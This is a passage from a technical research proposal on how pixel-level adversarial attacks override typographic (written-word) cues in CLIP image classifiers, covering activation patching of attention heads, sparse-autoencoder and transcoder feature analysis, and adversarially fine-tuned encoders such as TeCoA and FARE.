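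With two other attacks, only swapping nearly all the channels lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 that sharply, although the ranking of the channels was almost the same. This is probably because these attacks search for the smallest change that works and stop just after the class flips, so leaving out any part of the change can restore the correct class. The same problem would arise with stickers. If "dog" leads "truck" by only 0.5, restoring almost any head might return the classification to "truck". Experimenters should therefore attack at a fixed budget and measure the margin as well as the winning class.

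### The four-image experiment

The proposed experiment uses four versions of each picture. They share a pixel grid, so each position in one run corresponds to the same position in the others.

| Version | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Plain picture | Shows what transplanted activations do when there is no word |
| Picture with a sticker | Supplies the unattacked activations |
| The same stickered picture, attacked | Supplies the attacked activations |
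| The stickered picture with equal-sized random noise | Shows what a disturbance of that size does by itself |

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), a study of language models, replaces a head's output just before the matrix that writes it into the residual stream, and lets all other heads and positions run as usual. The main experiment in a CLIP-style model would swap the output at the same point, only for the class token, where Dyslexify also intervenes.

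The experimenter copies the reading heads' outputs from the unattacked run into the attacked one and records the margin. The next run does the same for all the other heads instead. Two more runs reverse the direction, copying attacked outputs into the unattacked run. The result of restoring activations is the recovered fraction,

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{attacked}}}{m_{\text{unattacked}} - m_{\text{attacked}}}$$

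The recovered fraction is 0 if the swap changes nothing and 1 if it undoes the attack's whole effect on the margin. For example, if the attack moves the margin from −7 to +4, a patched margin of +3 gives a recovered fraction of 0.09, and a patched margin of −6 gives 0.91. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) scales its results the same way, dividing the effect of restoring one component by the total effect of the corruption.

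Restoring all 144 heads at the class token is a simple check for programming errors, because the fraction should then be 1, apart from rounding. The class token gets information about the picture only through the heads, so if every head adds what it added in the unattacked run, the class token must end up the same as in that run.

The experimenter should run each swap in two versions. In the first version, later heads respond normally to the changed class token. In the second, the experimenter fixes every head's output at the class token, taking the reading heads' outputs from one run and all the other heads' outputs from the other run. The difference between the two results shows how much the later heads' responses change the swap's effect.

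### What the results would mean

The invented example of a ship with a TRUCK sticker shows what to expect when all heads' outputs are fixed. Before the attack, the reading heads contribute −6 to the margin of "dog" over "truck" and everything else contributes −1. The table assumes contributions add up. Its last column gives the winning class after copying the attacked reading heads' outputs into the run on the plain picture of the ship.

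| Explanation | R, reading heads restored | R, other heads restored | Margin with attacked reading heads in the unattacked run | Winner on the plain picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading outweighed | 0 | 1 | −7 | truck |
| Reading redirected | 1 | 0 | +4 | dog |
| Reading blocked, with added evidence for "dog" | 0.55 | 0.45 | −1 | ship |

The plain picture gives the clearest test because it contains neither the word nor the perturbation. If inserting the reading heads' outputs from the attacked image makes CLIP classify the plain picture as a truck, those heads are still transmitting the word. If CLIP classifies it as a dog, they are transmitting evidence for the target. The experimenter should first confirm that the same heads' outputs from the unattacked image make "truck" win on the plain picture. If they don't, the list of reading heads is probably incomplete.

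As in the score decomposition, the margin alone doesn't distinguish blocking from redirection, so the experimenter also has to record the scores for "dog", "truck" and "ship" separately.

Separate scores also protect against a false recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that damaging a model can improve a score difference by making its outputs more even. In this example, a swap that made all the scores equal would bring the margin to 0 and the recovered fraction to 0.36, even though CLIP could no longer tell a truck from a dog.

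*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* uses two controls that would also work here. One patches the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit. The other patches the correct heads with activations from an unsuitable source, such as the same ship with a FROG sticker. If the attack had redirected reading, the FROG activations would remove the false evidence for "dog" without restoring "truck", and the recovered fraction might be about 0.45 instead of 1. If the attack had only outweighed the word, the FROG activations would remove the remaining evidence for "truck", raising the margin to about +10 and giving a fraction of −0.55.

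### How swaps can mislead

A patched run combines activations that may never occur together for an ordinary picture, so the later layers may respond oddly. One check is to copy the reading heads' outputs from the noisy picture into the unattacked run, which should barely change the margin. A larger change means the mixing itself is disruptive. Another check uses the output lengths from *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. If later heads' outputs are far longer or shorter after a swap than on ordinary pictures, the result may be unreliable.

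Other heads may also compensate for a disruption. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of language models in which backup components restored about 70% of the effect that researchers had removed. Suppose an experimenter mean-ablates the reading heads on the unattacked ship picture. Losing their contribution of −6 should move the margin from −7 to −1. If other heads replace 70% of it, the margin moves only to −5.2, and the reading heads look much less important than they are. Holding the other heads' outputs fixed prevents this.

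Recovered fractions often don't add up to 1. For example, restoring only the reading heads might give a margin of +3 (a fraction of 0.09) and restoring only the other heads +2 (0.18), although restoring both undoes the attack completely. This happens when the word wins only if both groups are intact. Swapping in the opposite direction shows that the attack can override the word through either group. With all other outputs held fixed, the attacked reading heads move the unattacked margin from −7 to +2, and the attacked other heads move it to +3.

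Averaging each group's results over the two directions gives shares that add up to 100%, here 45% for the reading heads and 55% for the others. But the averages don't show that either group alone could override the word almost as well as both together, so it is better to report all four margins. Fractions can also exceed 1, because some heads may work against the attack. Restoring only the heads that helped it can then push the margin below its original value.

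Patching can also remove a conflict without showing how the model resolves it. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) raises this objection for language models given contradictory examples. Restoring heads that detect the contradiction makes the model's task easier, so those heads appear to resolve it. In CLIP, restoring the outputs of all first-layer heads at every position might undo most of the attack under any of the three explanations. That would show that the perturbation passes through the first layer, but not how it overrides the word.

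Results from the end of the encoder can be equally unhelpful. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) traced a failure of contrastive encoders, which include CLIP, to components that pool and project the image representation. For Fort's attack, restoring the final class token would always give a fraction of 1, because the image embedding depends only on that token.

### Attacking the altered model

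A model may recover after a swap only because the swap disrupts a perturbation tuned to the intact model. The same doubt applies to Islam and colleagues' results. *Input-specific Attention Subnetworks for Adversarial Detection* (2022) uses the fragility of such perturbations to detect attacks on text classifiers. Its method switches some attention heads on and others off, because the output should change more for adversarial inputs than for ordinary ones.

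The remedy is to run a new attack on the altered model. At every step of projected gradient descent, the experimenter fixes the reading heads' outputs at the class token to their values for the unattacked picture, so no gradient flows through them. If the attack still succeeds with about the same perturbation budget, it doesn't need to change those outputs. If the smallest successful budget rises sharply, changing them is important to the attack. Because removing any route may make the attack harder, the experimenter also runs the attack with an equal number of other late heads fixed, for comparison.

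The opposite version runs a new attack with all the other heads' outputs fixed, so only the reading heads can respond to the perturbation. The attacker can change the image embedding only through what the reading heads deliver to the class token. If even perturbations of up to 8/255 can't make the model choose "dog", redirection is probably not the whole explanation. If very small perturbations are enough, redirection is possible, but the original attack may still have worked in another way, so the swaps are needed to show what it did.

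### When a circuit explains the attack

Żukowska and colleagues call a circuit faithful if the model performs nearly as well with only the circuit intact as it does with everything intact. For a performance measure $\mathcal{M}$, all connections E and the circuit's connections $E_C$,

$$\mathcal{M}(E) - \mathcal{M}(E_C) \le \epsilon$$

where ε is here the largest acceptable loss of performance, not the perturbation budget. The measure should differ from the one used to select the circuit. Even so, a faithful circuit may be far larger than necessary, and it may fail on other pictures. The following stricter standard for pixel attacks is a proposal, with thresholds that experimenters should fix in advance.

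| Requirement | Test | Suggested threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit suffices | Copy its attacked outputs into the unattacked run | The target wins on at least 80% of pictures |
| The attack needs it | Restore its outputs in the attacked run, then attack afresh with them fixed | The written class wins again on at least 80% of pictures; the fresh attack needs at least twice the budget |
| It is small | Count its heads and compare it with 100 random sets of the same size | At most 14 of 144 heads; no random set does as well |
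| It predicts | Apply the same list of heads to new photographs, words and targets | Predicted recovered fractions are within 0.1 on average |

The size of the set matters because enough heads will always recover the original margin. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it more impressive to recover 80% of performance with 1% of the components than 90% with 10%. If the attack outweighs the word, "all heads except the reading heads" might pass the first two tests, but that set could contain more than 130 heads. The experimenter would still have to find which of them supply the evidence for "dog".

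Redundancy could make a circuit fail the second test even if the attack normally uses it. An attacker who can't use one group of heads may use another with almost no increase in the perturbation budget. The circuit would then explain how the original perturbation worked, but not why CLIP is vulnerable to such perturbations in general.

There may also be more than one valid circuit. When Żukowska and colleagues repeated their search for the same class with different pictures, the circuits shared 60–80% of the connections that appeared in either one. For two circuits of 100 connections each, that means 75 to 89 in common. The circuit behind a pixel attack could vary even more, because the attacker computes a new perturbation for every picture. If the important heads change from one picture to the next, no fixed list will pass the last test. The explanation would then have to use the picture,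 word and target to predict which heads matter.

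## Using sparse features to see what the perturbation adds

Swapping the outputs of attention heads can show which heads an attack depends on, but it reveals little about what those heads transmit. When a perturbation raises the score for "dog", it may be activating the same internal features as a photograph of a dog, the features for the written word DOG, or hundreds of unrelated features that each raise the score slightly. Sparse autoencoders could help distinguish these cases. Researchers have used them to study how CLIP responds to pixel attacks and, separately, to misleading written words. The experiment proposed below combines the two.

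### Describing an activation with a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder rewrites the vector h at one position of a layer as

$$h = \hat h + e, \qquad \hat h = \sum_j f_j\, n_j + b$$

Here $n_j$ is the direction of feature j, $f_j \ge 0$ is how strongly the feature is active, b is a constant vector, and e is the reconstruction error, the part of h that the dictionary fails to capture. Training minimises

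$$L = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

The first term penalises the error. The second penalises activity, which drives most of the $f_j$ to zero. Top-K versions drop the second term and keep only the K largest activations.

The penalty on activity can hide small changes made by a pixel attack. If h consists of a single feature with strength a, the loss is $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. The dictionary therefore understates the feature by λ/2, and omits it if a is below λ/2. An attack that raised a hundred features by less than λ/2 each might leave the list of active features unchanged and show up only in the reconstruction error.

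In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries for every layer of a ViT-B/32 CLIP encoder. Each dictionary describes a vector of 768 numbers using 49,152 possible features. A typical image patch had 300 to 700 active features, compared with 20 to 50 for a word in the language model GPT-2. The class token had few active features in the early layers and many more from about layer 6 or 7, roughly where word probes start to succeed. Hundreds of active features are therefore normal in CLIP and don't by themselves indicate an attack.

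Most features also have little effect on the output. The researchers raised 12,000 features of the last layer one at a time and measured how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Only 1,322 features passed their threshold for a strong, focused effect. Features still allowed much finer control than neurons. In a sample of a quarter of the features and a quarter of the neurons, the features could single out about 550 of the words, compared with only about 50 for the neurons.

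These dictionaries describe the residual stream, so they could capture evidence for "dog" from any component. A dictionary for a single head, like those used to find CLIP's reading heads, covers only what that head writes.

### Features under pixel attack

In an appendix to the 2025 version of *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson and colleagues applied such dictionaries to attacked pictures without pasted words. This is the comparison of 10,000 picture pairs mentioned earlier. They used a ViT-B/32 CLIP model trained on DataComp, along with public dictionaries of 49,152 features. Some of the dictionaries were trained on the class token and others on the average of the patch vectors.

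Before comparing features, they tested whether the dictionaries capture what makes the attack work. They replaced the activations of one layer with the dictionary's reconstruction, discarding the error, and ran the later layers as usual. The table gives the percentage of pictures that the model then classified correctly. Layer numbers start at 0, so layer 11 is the last.

| Pictures | No dictionary | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
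|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 86 |
| Attacked | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| With random noise | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 85 |

At layers 2, 5 and 8, the attack almost always still worked after reconstruction. At layer 11, reconstruction restored the correct class for 11% of attacked pictures, so some of the change that caused the misclassification was probably in the reconstruction error. But the layer 11 dictionary is also the least reliable of the four, because reconstructing with it made the model misclassify 14% of the original pictures.

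The early-layer results may look better than they are. The table gives one figure per layer without separating the two kinds of dictionary. If a dictionary rewrites only the class token at layer 2, the attack can bypass it through the patches, because the class token has collected little information about the picture by then. The accuracies also count any wrong answer as a surviving attack, even if the reconstruction changed "dog" to "frog". Measuring the margin would show whether the reconstruction preserves the push towards the attacker's target.

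Stevinson and colleagues then compared the features of original, attacked and noisy pictures at every layer. They plotted the number of active features, their average strength, the number of distinct features active across the image set, and the overlap between active sets. They did this with two activation thresholds, 0.1 for the strongest features and 0.001 to include weak ones. These measures can show whether an attack changes the features more than noise does, but they can't distinguish dog features from unrelated ones because they don't capture what each feature responds to. The researchers describe the analysis as a preliminary test of feasibility.

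*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a method for detecting attacked images in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. The researchers trained dictionaries of 32,768 features at nine places in the model and ranked each feature by how much more active it was on attacked pictures than on clean ones. Detection became stable only when they used at least 128 of the top-ranked features, which they take as evidence that attacks typically appear in the joint activity of many features.

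However, a feature that reveals an attack needn't contribute to its success. In the first vision layer, different attack methods activated many of the same features, and features chosen with one method detected 91% of pictures attacked with another. In the layer that passes visual information to the language model, the figure was 35%. The researchers suggest that early features respond to fine textures that attacks share, while later ones reflect broader changes that differ between attacks. In a sticker experiment, attacking the same picture once towards "dog" and once towards "frog" would help to separate features that contribute to the attack from those that only reveal it. Features that rise equally in both cases may only mark the presence of a perturbation.

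### Suppressing the features for writing

Joseph and colleagues showed that removing a small set of features weakens written words. They took photographs from ImageNet-100, made copies with misleading words added, and compared the average activation of every feature in the last layer:

$$F = \big\{\, j : \mathbb{E}_{\text{with words}}[f_j] > \mathbb{E}_{\text{without}}[f_j] + \tau \,\big\}$$

They then added every feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with one already selected. Random directions are far less similar than that, so the added features were related to the first ones, though far from identical. With τ set to 1, the final list contained 495 of the 49,152 features. Setting these to zero lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 0.7 percentage points. The table compares the method's accuracy, in percent, with that of Azuma and Matsui's learned caption prefix on three sets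 of photographs with misleading words.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 63 | 54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 73 | 66 | 83 |
| 495 features removed | 72 | 67 | 79 |
| Both | 73 | 67 | 88 |

Removing about 1% of the features worked nearly as well as the trained prefix. Combining the two improved results further on only one of the three sets, which suggests that on the other two they mostly correct the same mistakes.

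The list of 495 features has two limitations for studying pixel attacks. Joseph and colleagues selected features that are more active when a picture contains writing, so some may respond to any lettering, regardless of the word. Finding features for a particular word would require comparing TRUCK stickers with stickers that have other words on them. The researchers also studied words only at the last layer, so the result doesn't show which layer first represents the word. Their other tests suggest that the best layer for suppressing features depends on what one wants to remove. Suppressing blond-hair features to improve gender classification worked best at layers 7 and 8, while suppressing features for land or water backgrounds worked best at layer 2.

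*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 vision-language models and compared features on ordinary and misleading pictures, without removing any features. The misleading pictures were RTA-100, difficult unaltered photographs from ImageNet-A, and generated images of animals in confusing scenes. The researchers recorded how often each feature was active, how strongly, and how evenly its activity was spread over the class labels (its entropy). On the ordinary pictures, from ImageNet, strong features with high entropy dominated. The misleading sets produced many more features that were rarely active and specific to a few classes. Jia and colleagues conclude that misleading pictures distract the model by activating specialised features that are normally dormant.

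Part of this difference could come from the number of classes in each dataset. Entropy can't exceed the logarithm of that number, which is 10 bits for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 6.6 bits for the 100 in RTA-100 and 3.3 bits for the ten kinds of animals in the generated images. The same feature could therefore look more specific on a misleading set just because that set has fewer classes. The comparison would be more convincing if it used the same photographs with and without words. It also included no pixel attacks, so we can't tell from it whether a perturbation activates the same dormant features.

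### Comparing the same sticker before and after an attack

The proposed experiment uses the earlier example, in which a perturbation makes CLIP classify a ship with a TRUCK sticker as a dog. The dictionaries should be trained on the exact encoder under attack, with separate ones for the class token and for individual patches. Averaging the patches would dilute the sticker's signal, since the sticker may cover only 5 of 49 patches. The training pictures should include many different written words, since a dictionary may have no feature for TRUCK if the word rarely appears in them.

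To check the reconstruction error before ranking features, the experimenter replaces the activations at every position of one layer with the dictionary's reconstructions and measures the margin of "dog" over "truck". In the example, the attack moves this margin from −7 to +4 with the original activations, a change of 11 points. If the margin goes from −6.5 to +3 with the reconstructions, the dictionary preserves 9.5 of the 11 points and its features are worth examining. If it goes only from −6.5 to −5, most of the attack's effect is in the reconstruction error, and ranking the features would explain very little.

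A dictionary with a small average error can still fail this test. Suppose it captures 95% of the squared length of the image embedding. The error is then 22% as long as the embedding, because $\sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.22$. If the text embeddings for "dog" and "truck" have a cosine similarity of 0.8, moving the image embedding by about 17% of its length is enough to shift the margin by 11 points, so the error could contain the whole attack. Comparing error sizes wouldn't reveal this. In Qwen2.5-VL, the error was nearly the same size for clean and attacked pictures, but its direction could still have changed.

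A second check is to add the reconstruction error from the attacked picture, $e'$, to the reconstruction of the original picture's activations, $\hat h$. If CLIP then chooses "dog", the perturbation can override the word without changing any feature in the dictionary at that layer.

To label the features, the experimenter would compare each one's activity on unattacked photographs of dogs without text, photographs of other things with DOG stickers, and those same photographs with TRUCK and blank stickers. Some features in the late layers will probably respond to both dogs and the word DOG, as the multimodal neurons in CLIP's ResNets do, and these need their own label. Features in earlier layers, particularly at the sticker's patches, should be easier to separate into those that respond to dogs and those that respond to the word.

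**Ranking by effect.** The features that change most aren't necessarily the ones that matter. With g for the gradient of the margin with respect to h, attribution patching estimates the effect of feature j as

$$c_j = (f'_j - f_j)\; n_j \cdot g$$

and that of the error is $c_e = (e'-e)\cdot g$. Adding these over all features and positions in a layer gives an estimate of the total change in the margin. The estimate improves if g is the average of gradients taken at several points between the original and attacked activations.

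**Resetting and measuring again.** For a chosen set of features S, the experimenter restores the original strengths and leaves everything else, including the error, as the attack made it:

$$h_{\text{reset}} = h' - \sum_{j\in S} (f'_j - f_j)\, n_j$$

Resetting features is better than setting them to zero, since zeroing would further weaken a "truck" feature that the attack had already weakened. Keeping the error also matters, because discarding it can cause misclassifications, as it did at layer 11 in Stevinson and colleagues' test.

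The later layers then compute a new margin, and the fraction of the 11 points that disappears measures the features' effect. The table shows how to interpret each outcome if the dictionary passed the error check.

| Resetting these features undoes most of the attack | Most natural interpretation |
|---|---|
| Features for pictured dogs, which had risen | Reading outweighed by ordinary evidence for dogs |
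| Features for the word DOG, which had risen | Reading redirected |
| Features for the word TRUCK, which had fallen | Reading blocked, if "ship" also fails to win for another reason |
| Hundreds of features unrelated to dogs or writing | Reading outweighed by many small effects |

As with the head swaps, the third row requires the scores for all three classes, because blocking alone should make CLIP choose the ship.

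To decide whether an attack relies on unusually many features, one can count how many of the top-ranked features must be reset to undo 80% of the change in the margin, then compare that number with the count for an ordinary change of class, such as replacing the ship with a real dog or the TRUCK sticker with a DOG sticker. Two further controls would be to reset random sets of features that changed by similar amounts, and to reset the same top-ranked features on a picture with random noise.

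### When the features mislead

An active "dog" feature may be a product of interference between overlapping features. In an earlier invented example, a perturbation raised 100 unrelated features by 0.2 each, and their overlaps with the "dog" direction added up to 1. A sparse autoencoder might describe this as one active dog feature, because its training favours short descriptions. But if the 100 directions are at right angles to one another apart from their shared overlap with "dog", the perturbation also adds a component of length about 2 at right angles to "dog". This remainder has to appear in other features or in the autoencoder's error. An active dog feature with an unusually large remainder is therefore weaker evidence for ordinary dog features than one that activates the way it does for a photograph.

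Attackers can also manipulate dictionary features. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in three language models by adding or replacing a single token. This change could nearly double the overlap between the most active features of two unrelated texts, or reduce a text's overlap with its own original features to 20–30%. The researchers also tried to switch individual features on or off. They succeeded with more than 60% of the selected features, and with about 90% when switching off strongly active ones.

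The attacks changed the features a great deal but seemed to affect the underlying models much less. Li and colleagues trained linear probes to detect a broad property of each text, such as whether it was harmful or had a positive tone. After the attacks, the share of texts in which the probes missed the property rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and in most cases by less than 2. If CLIP's dictionaries behave the same way, a large change in the features of an attacked picture might indicate little about why the classification changed.

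Li and colleagues optimised their changes to move the features, whereas the attacker in Fort's experiments optimises a class score and has no reason to produce a misleading set of features. This only partly answers the objection, because features also shift without an attacker. Replacing a word with a synonym lowered the overlap with the original features to about 70%. But these replacements never switched any of the selected individual features on or off, so a change in one well-understood feature may be more trustworthy than a change in the whole set.

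The probes are also a coarse test of whether the model's activations stayed the same, because each one detects a single yes-or-no property. A text can remain harmful while one of its words changes meaning, so some of the changes in the features may have accurately reflected a change in the text. Li and colleagues suggest using such attacks to filter out unreliable features, and say their results aren't a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

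In the sticker experiment, the best protection against an unstable dictionary is to judge each feature by how much the margin changes when the experimenter resets it. Resetting a feature that changed only because of the instability should have little effect. Repeating the analysis with a second dictionary, trained from a different random starting point, would also help. Top-K dictionaries need particular care, since a feature ranked 64th can drop out of a list of 64 after a tiny change, even though its strength before the cut-off is almost the same.

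A stronger test attacks the explanation directly. The experimenter would search for a perturbation that maximises

$$J = m(x+\delta) - \mu \sum_j \big(f_j(x+\delta) - f_j(x)\big)^2$$

where m is the margin and μ sets the penalty for changing the features. As with the fresh attacks on fixed heads, the attack doesn't need these features if "dog" still wins at about the same perturbation budget while they barely change.

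### Tracing features through the layers

A list of changed features at one layer doesn't show what caused them to change. Transcoders make it possible to trace effects between layers. A sparse autoencoder reproduces its own input, whereas a transcoder imitates an MLP. It receives the MLP's input x and learns to predict the MLP's output through a small number of active features. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025), which applies the technique to biological data, gives the loss as

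$$L = \lVert \hat x - \mathrm{MLP}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

where $\hat x$ is the transcoder's output and z contains its feature activations. Since the features replace the MLP's own neurons, one can calculate how much a feature in one layer contributes to a feature in a later one.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this to build graphs for models that process both images and text. The contribution of a source feature s to a target t is

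$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation. The weight $w_{s\to t}$ combines the direction that the source writes, the direction that the target responds to, and the effect of everything in between, which the method holds fixed at its values for the input in question. The researchers drop negligible connections, and people then interpret the remaining graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends transcoders to FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates images, and finds that they balance sparsity and faithfulness about as well as sparse autoencoders do. Both studies show that feature tracing is feasible in models that handle images, but neither addresses how a classifier resolves a conflict between a word and a pixel attack.

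Applied to CLIP, the graphs could help to locate blocked reading. Let s be a feature for TRUCK at the sticker's patches and t a "truck" feature at the class token, and let primes again mark the attacked picture. The change in the contribution splits exactly into two parts:

$$A' - A = (a'_s - a_s)\,w + a'_s\,(w' - w)$$

The first part measures how much the attack weakened the word at the sticker. The second measures how much it changed the route to the class token, for example by moving a head's attention elsewhere. Suppose the sticker feature has an activation of 5 both before and after the attack, but the route's weight falls from 0.8 to 0.1. The contribution then drops from 4 to 0.5, entirely because of the route. The word would still be represented at the sticker, but much less of its signal would reach the class token.

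The graph wouldn't explain why the route changed, because it treats the attention weights as given. To find out, the experimenter would have to restore the heads' original attention weights in the attacked run and check whether the "truck" feature reappears at the class token. Transcoders may also imitate the MLPs less accurately on attacked pictures than on the ordinary ones they were trained on. Before any tracing, the experimenter should therefore replace the MLPs with their transcoders and confirm that CLIP still chooses "dog". Li and colleagues suspect that transcoders are as easy to manipulate as sparse autoencoders, though they haven't tested this.

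## Comparing models that resist one influence but not the other

Written words and pixel attacks can each determine CLIP's classification, possibly through the same parts of the model. One way to test this is to make CLIP resist one influence and check whether it also resists the other. If training against pixel attacks leaves CLIP easy to mislead with words, and suppressing its reading heads leaves it easy to mislead with pixels, then the two influences must depend at least partly on different parts of the model. Researchers have published results for pixel-resistant models, but testing a model with suppressed reading heads is still a proposal.

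Either result alone would be weak evidence that the two influences work through separate mechanisms. If a model resists pixel attacks but not words, both might still act through the same component, with words affecting it more strongly. Halving that component's response could then stop a faint perturbation but not a large sticker. Ruling this out requires another model that resists words but not pixel attacks.

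Even a complete separation wouldn't show how Fort's attack overrides a word. The perturbation might normally redirect the reading heads and work through other parts of the encoder only when those heads are unavailable.

### Training CLIP against pixel attacks

TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) makes CLIP's image encoder more resistant by fine-tuning it on attacked ImageNet pictures. For a picture x with correct class y, write E(x) for the image embedding before rescaling and $T_k$ for the text embedding of class k. The loss is

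$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; -\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(E(x+\delta),T_y)\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\cos(E(x+\delta),T_k)\big)}$$

Projected gradient descent searches for the perturbation that makes the correct class least probable, and training then adjusts the encoder to make that class more probable again.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out two problems with this loss. It uses only ImageNet's class names, so training can distort how pictures relate to any other text. It also ignores the length of the embedding, which can therefore change arbitrarily. That harms larger systems that use the embedding without rescaling it. Their alternative, FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), needs no labels or text:

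$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \lVert E(x+\delta)-E_{\text{original}}(x)\rVert^2$$

It trains the encoder to give an attacked picture the embedding that the original CLIP gave the unattacked one.

Schlarmann and colleagues applied both methods to a ViT-L/14 encoder, using two passes through ImageNet and about 0.2% of CLIP's original training computation. The table shows percent accuracy on ImageNet and, after the slash, average accuracy on 13 other datasets.

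| Encoder (training budget) | Ordinary pictures | Attack, 2/255 | Attack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 / 73.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2 / 60.0 | 62.3 / 43.6 | 37.3 / 27.0 |
| FARE (2/255) | 74.2 / 67.0 | 46.1 / 43.1 | 16.6 / 20.5 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2 / 54.2 | 60.6 / 42.3 | 44.3 / 31.9 |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.4 / 61.1 | 52.4 / 45.9 | 33.3 / 32.4 |

Both methods give CLIP substantial resistance but reduce its accuracy on datasets other than ImageNet. FARE, whose training loss was designed to preserve that accuracy, reduces it less.

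Neither loss specifically trains the encoder to ignore misleading words. FARE might even preserve CLIP's response to them, since it keeps embeddings close to the originals. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the cosine with any text can change by at most

$$\frac{2\,\lVert E_{\text{new}}(x)-E_{\text{original}}(x)\rVert}{\lVert E_{\text{original}}(x)\rVert}$$

This guarantee is too loose to predict whether a written word will still determine the predicted class. If fine-tuning moves the embedding by 5% of its length, the limit is 0.1, or 10 points of class score, so the margin between two classes could change by up to 20 points.

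TeCoA and FARE leave the text encoder unchanged, so any change in CLIP's response to a sticker must come from the image encoder. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) applies a similar loss to the text encoder, so the same inference would not hold for its models.

### How the early layers resist perturbations

*What Makes VLMs Robust?* traces most of this resistance to the first steps of the image encoder. The researchers replaced parts of standard CLIP with the matching parts of a FARE encoder, starting at the input, and measured accuracy on the Caltech256 object dataset under attacks of 4/255. Replacing only the layer that turns pixels into patch vectors raised accuracy from 0% to 55.0%. Replacing the first attention block as well raised it to 80.7%, and the remaining parts added little.

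The new input layer responds more to coarse patterns and less to fine ones. The first attention block gives almost the same output for photographs as for a white image, and its outputs for two unrelated photographs are also almost the same. Their average similarity is about 0.98 in FARE and TeCoA, compared with 0.37 in standard CLIP.

The model can still read when the attention output is nearly constant, because the block adds that output to the residual stream and the patch vectors still carry the picture's content to later layers. The researchers also found that the early blocks of standard CLIP resemble blocks three to six of the resistant models more than block one. Reading may therefore happen in different heads after fine-tuning, so experimenters should locate those heads again.

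The researchers imitated both changes without altering CLIP's weights by filtering out fine patterns and mixing a fixed set of vectors into the first attention block's output. On Caltech256, accuracy under attack was 57.5% with the filter alone, 44.2% with the fixed vectors alone, and 82.5% with both. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 88.1% to 86.9%.

The filter shows why a perturbation may disappear while a word survives. It multiplies a pattern that repeats D times across the picture by

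$$H = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D^2}{2\cdot 40^2}\right)$$

In a picture 224 pixels wide, stripes that alternate every pixel repeat 112 times, and the filter keeps 2% of their strength. Letter strokes 10 pixels wide, with gaps of the same width, repeat about 11 times, and the filter keeps 96% of their strength.

These changes may provide less resistance than this study's results suggest. FARE's average accuracy falls only from 56.2% to 52.8% under attacks of 4/255 in this study, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues measured a fall from 61.1% to 32.4%. The datasets differ somewhat, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Reusing attacks computed on standard CLIP to test the other models would produce this pattern, because such perturbations rarely work on resistant encoders. If the researchers did this, the part-by-part replacement shows only that changing the early layers disrupts perturbations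 made for standard CLIP. Computing new attacks for each partly replaced model would show whether the early layers themselves provide the resistance.

### Written words in pixel-resistant models

Jia and colleagues included four FARE and two TeCoA encoders in their audit. This "robust CLIP" group correctly classified 31.6% of the RTA-100 pictures and 34.17% of ImageNet-A, the set of difficult photographs without added text. Both figures were lower than for standard CLIP. In Liu and colleagues' tests, five OpenCLIP encoders scored between 50% and 61% on RTA-100, though those models had different weights.

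Heatmaps also show that resistance to small pixel changes doesn't make CLIP ignore words. In standard CLIP, the areas that most influence the classification shift from the object to the text. In the resistant models, the maps are smoother, but text still affects them.

Jia and colleagues go further and conclude that pixel-resistant training can make a model more vulnerable to written words. Accuracy alone can't show this, because a model can do worse on pictures with words just by recognising objects less well. Suppose a picture of a ship adds 10 points to the "ship" score and a TRUCK sticker adds 9 points to the "truck" score, so "ship" wins by 1. If fine-tuning reduces these to 6 and 8, "truck" wins by 2, even though the word has less effect than before.

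Results from LLaVA suggest that pixel-resistant training weakens reading. LLaVA answers questions about pictures by passing CLIP's output to a language model. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced only its image encoder. The table shows accuracy on unattacked pictures, in percent.

| Image encoder (training budget) | Questions about text in the picture (TextVQA) | General questions (VQAv2) |
|---|---|---|
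| Original CLIP | 37.1 | 74.5 |
| FARE (2/255) | 31.9 | 71.7 |
| FARE (4/255) | 27.6 | 68.3 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 24.1 | 66.9 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 20.7 | 63.2 |

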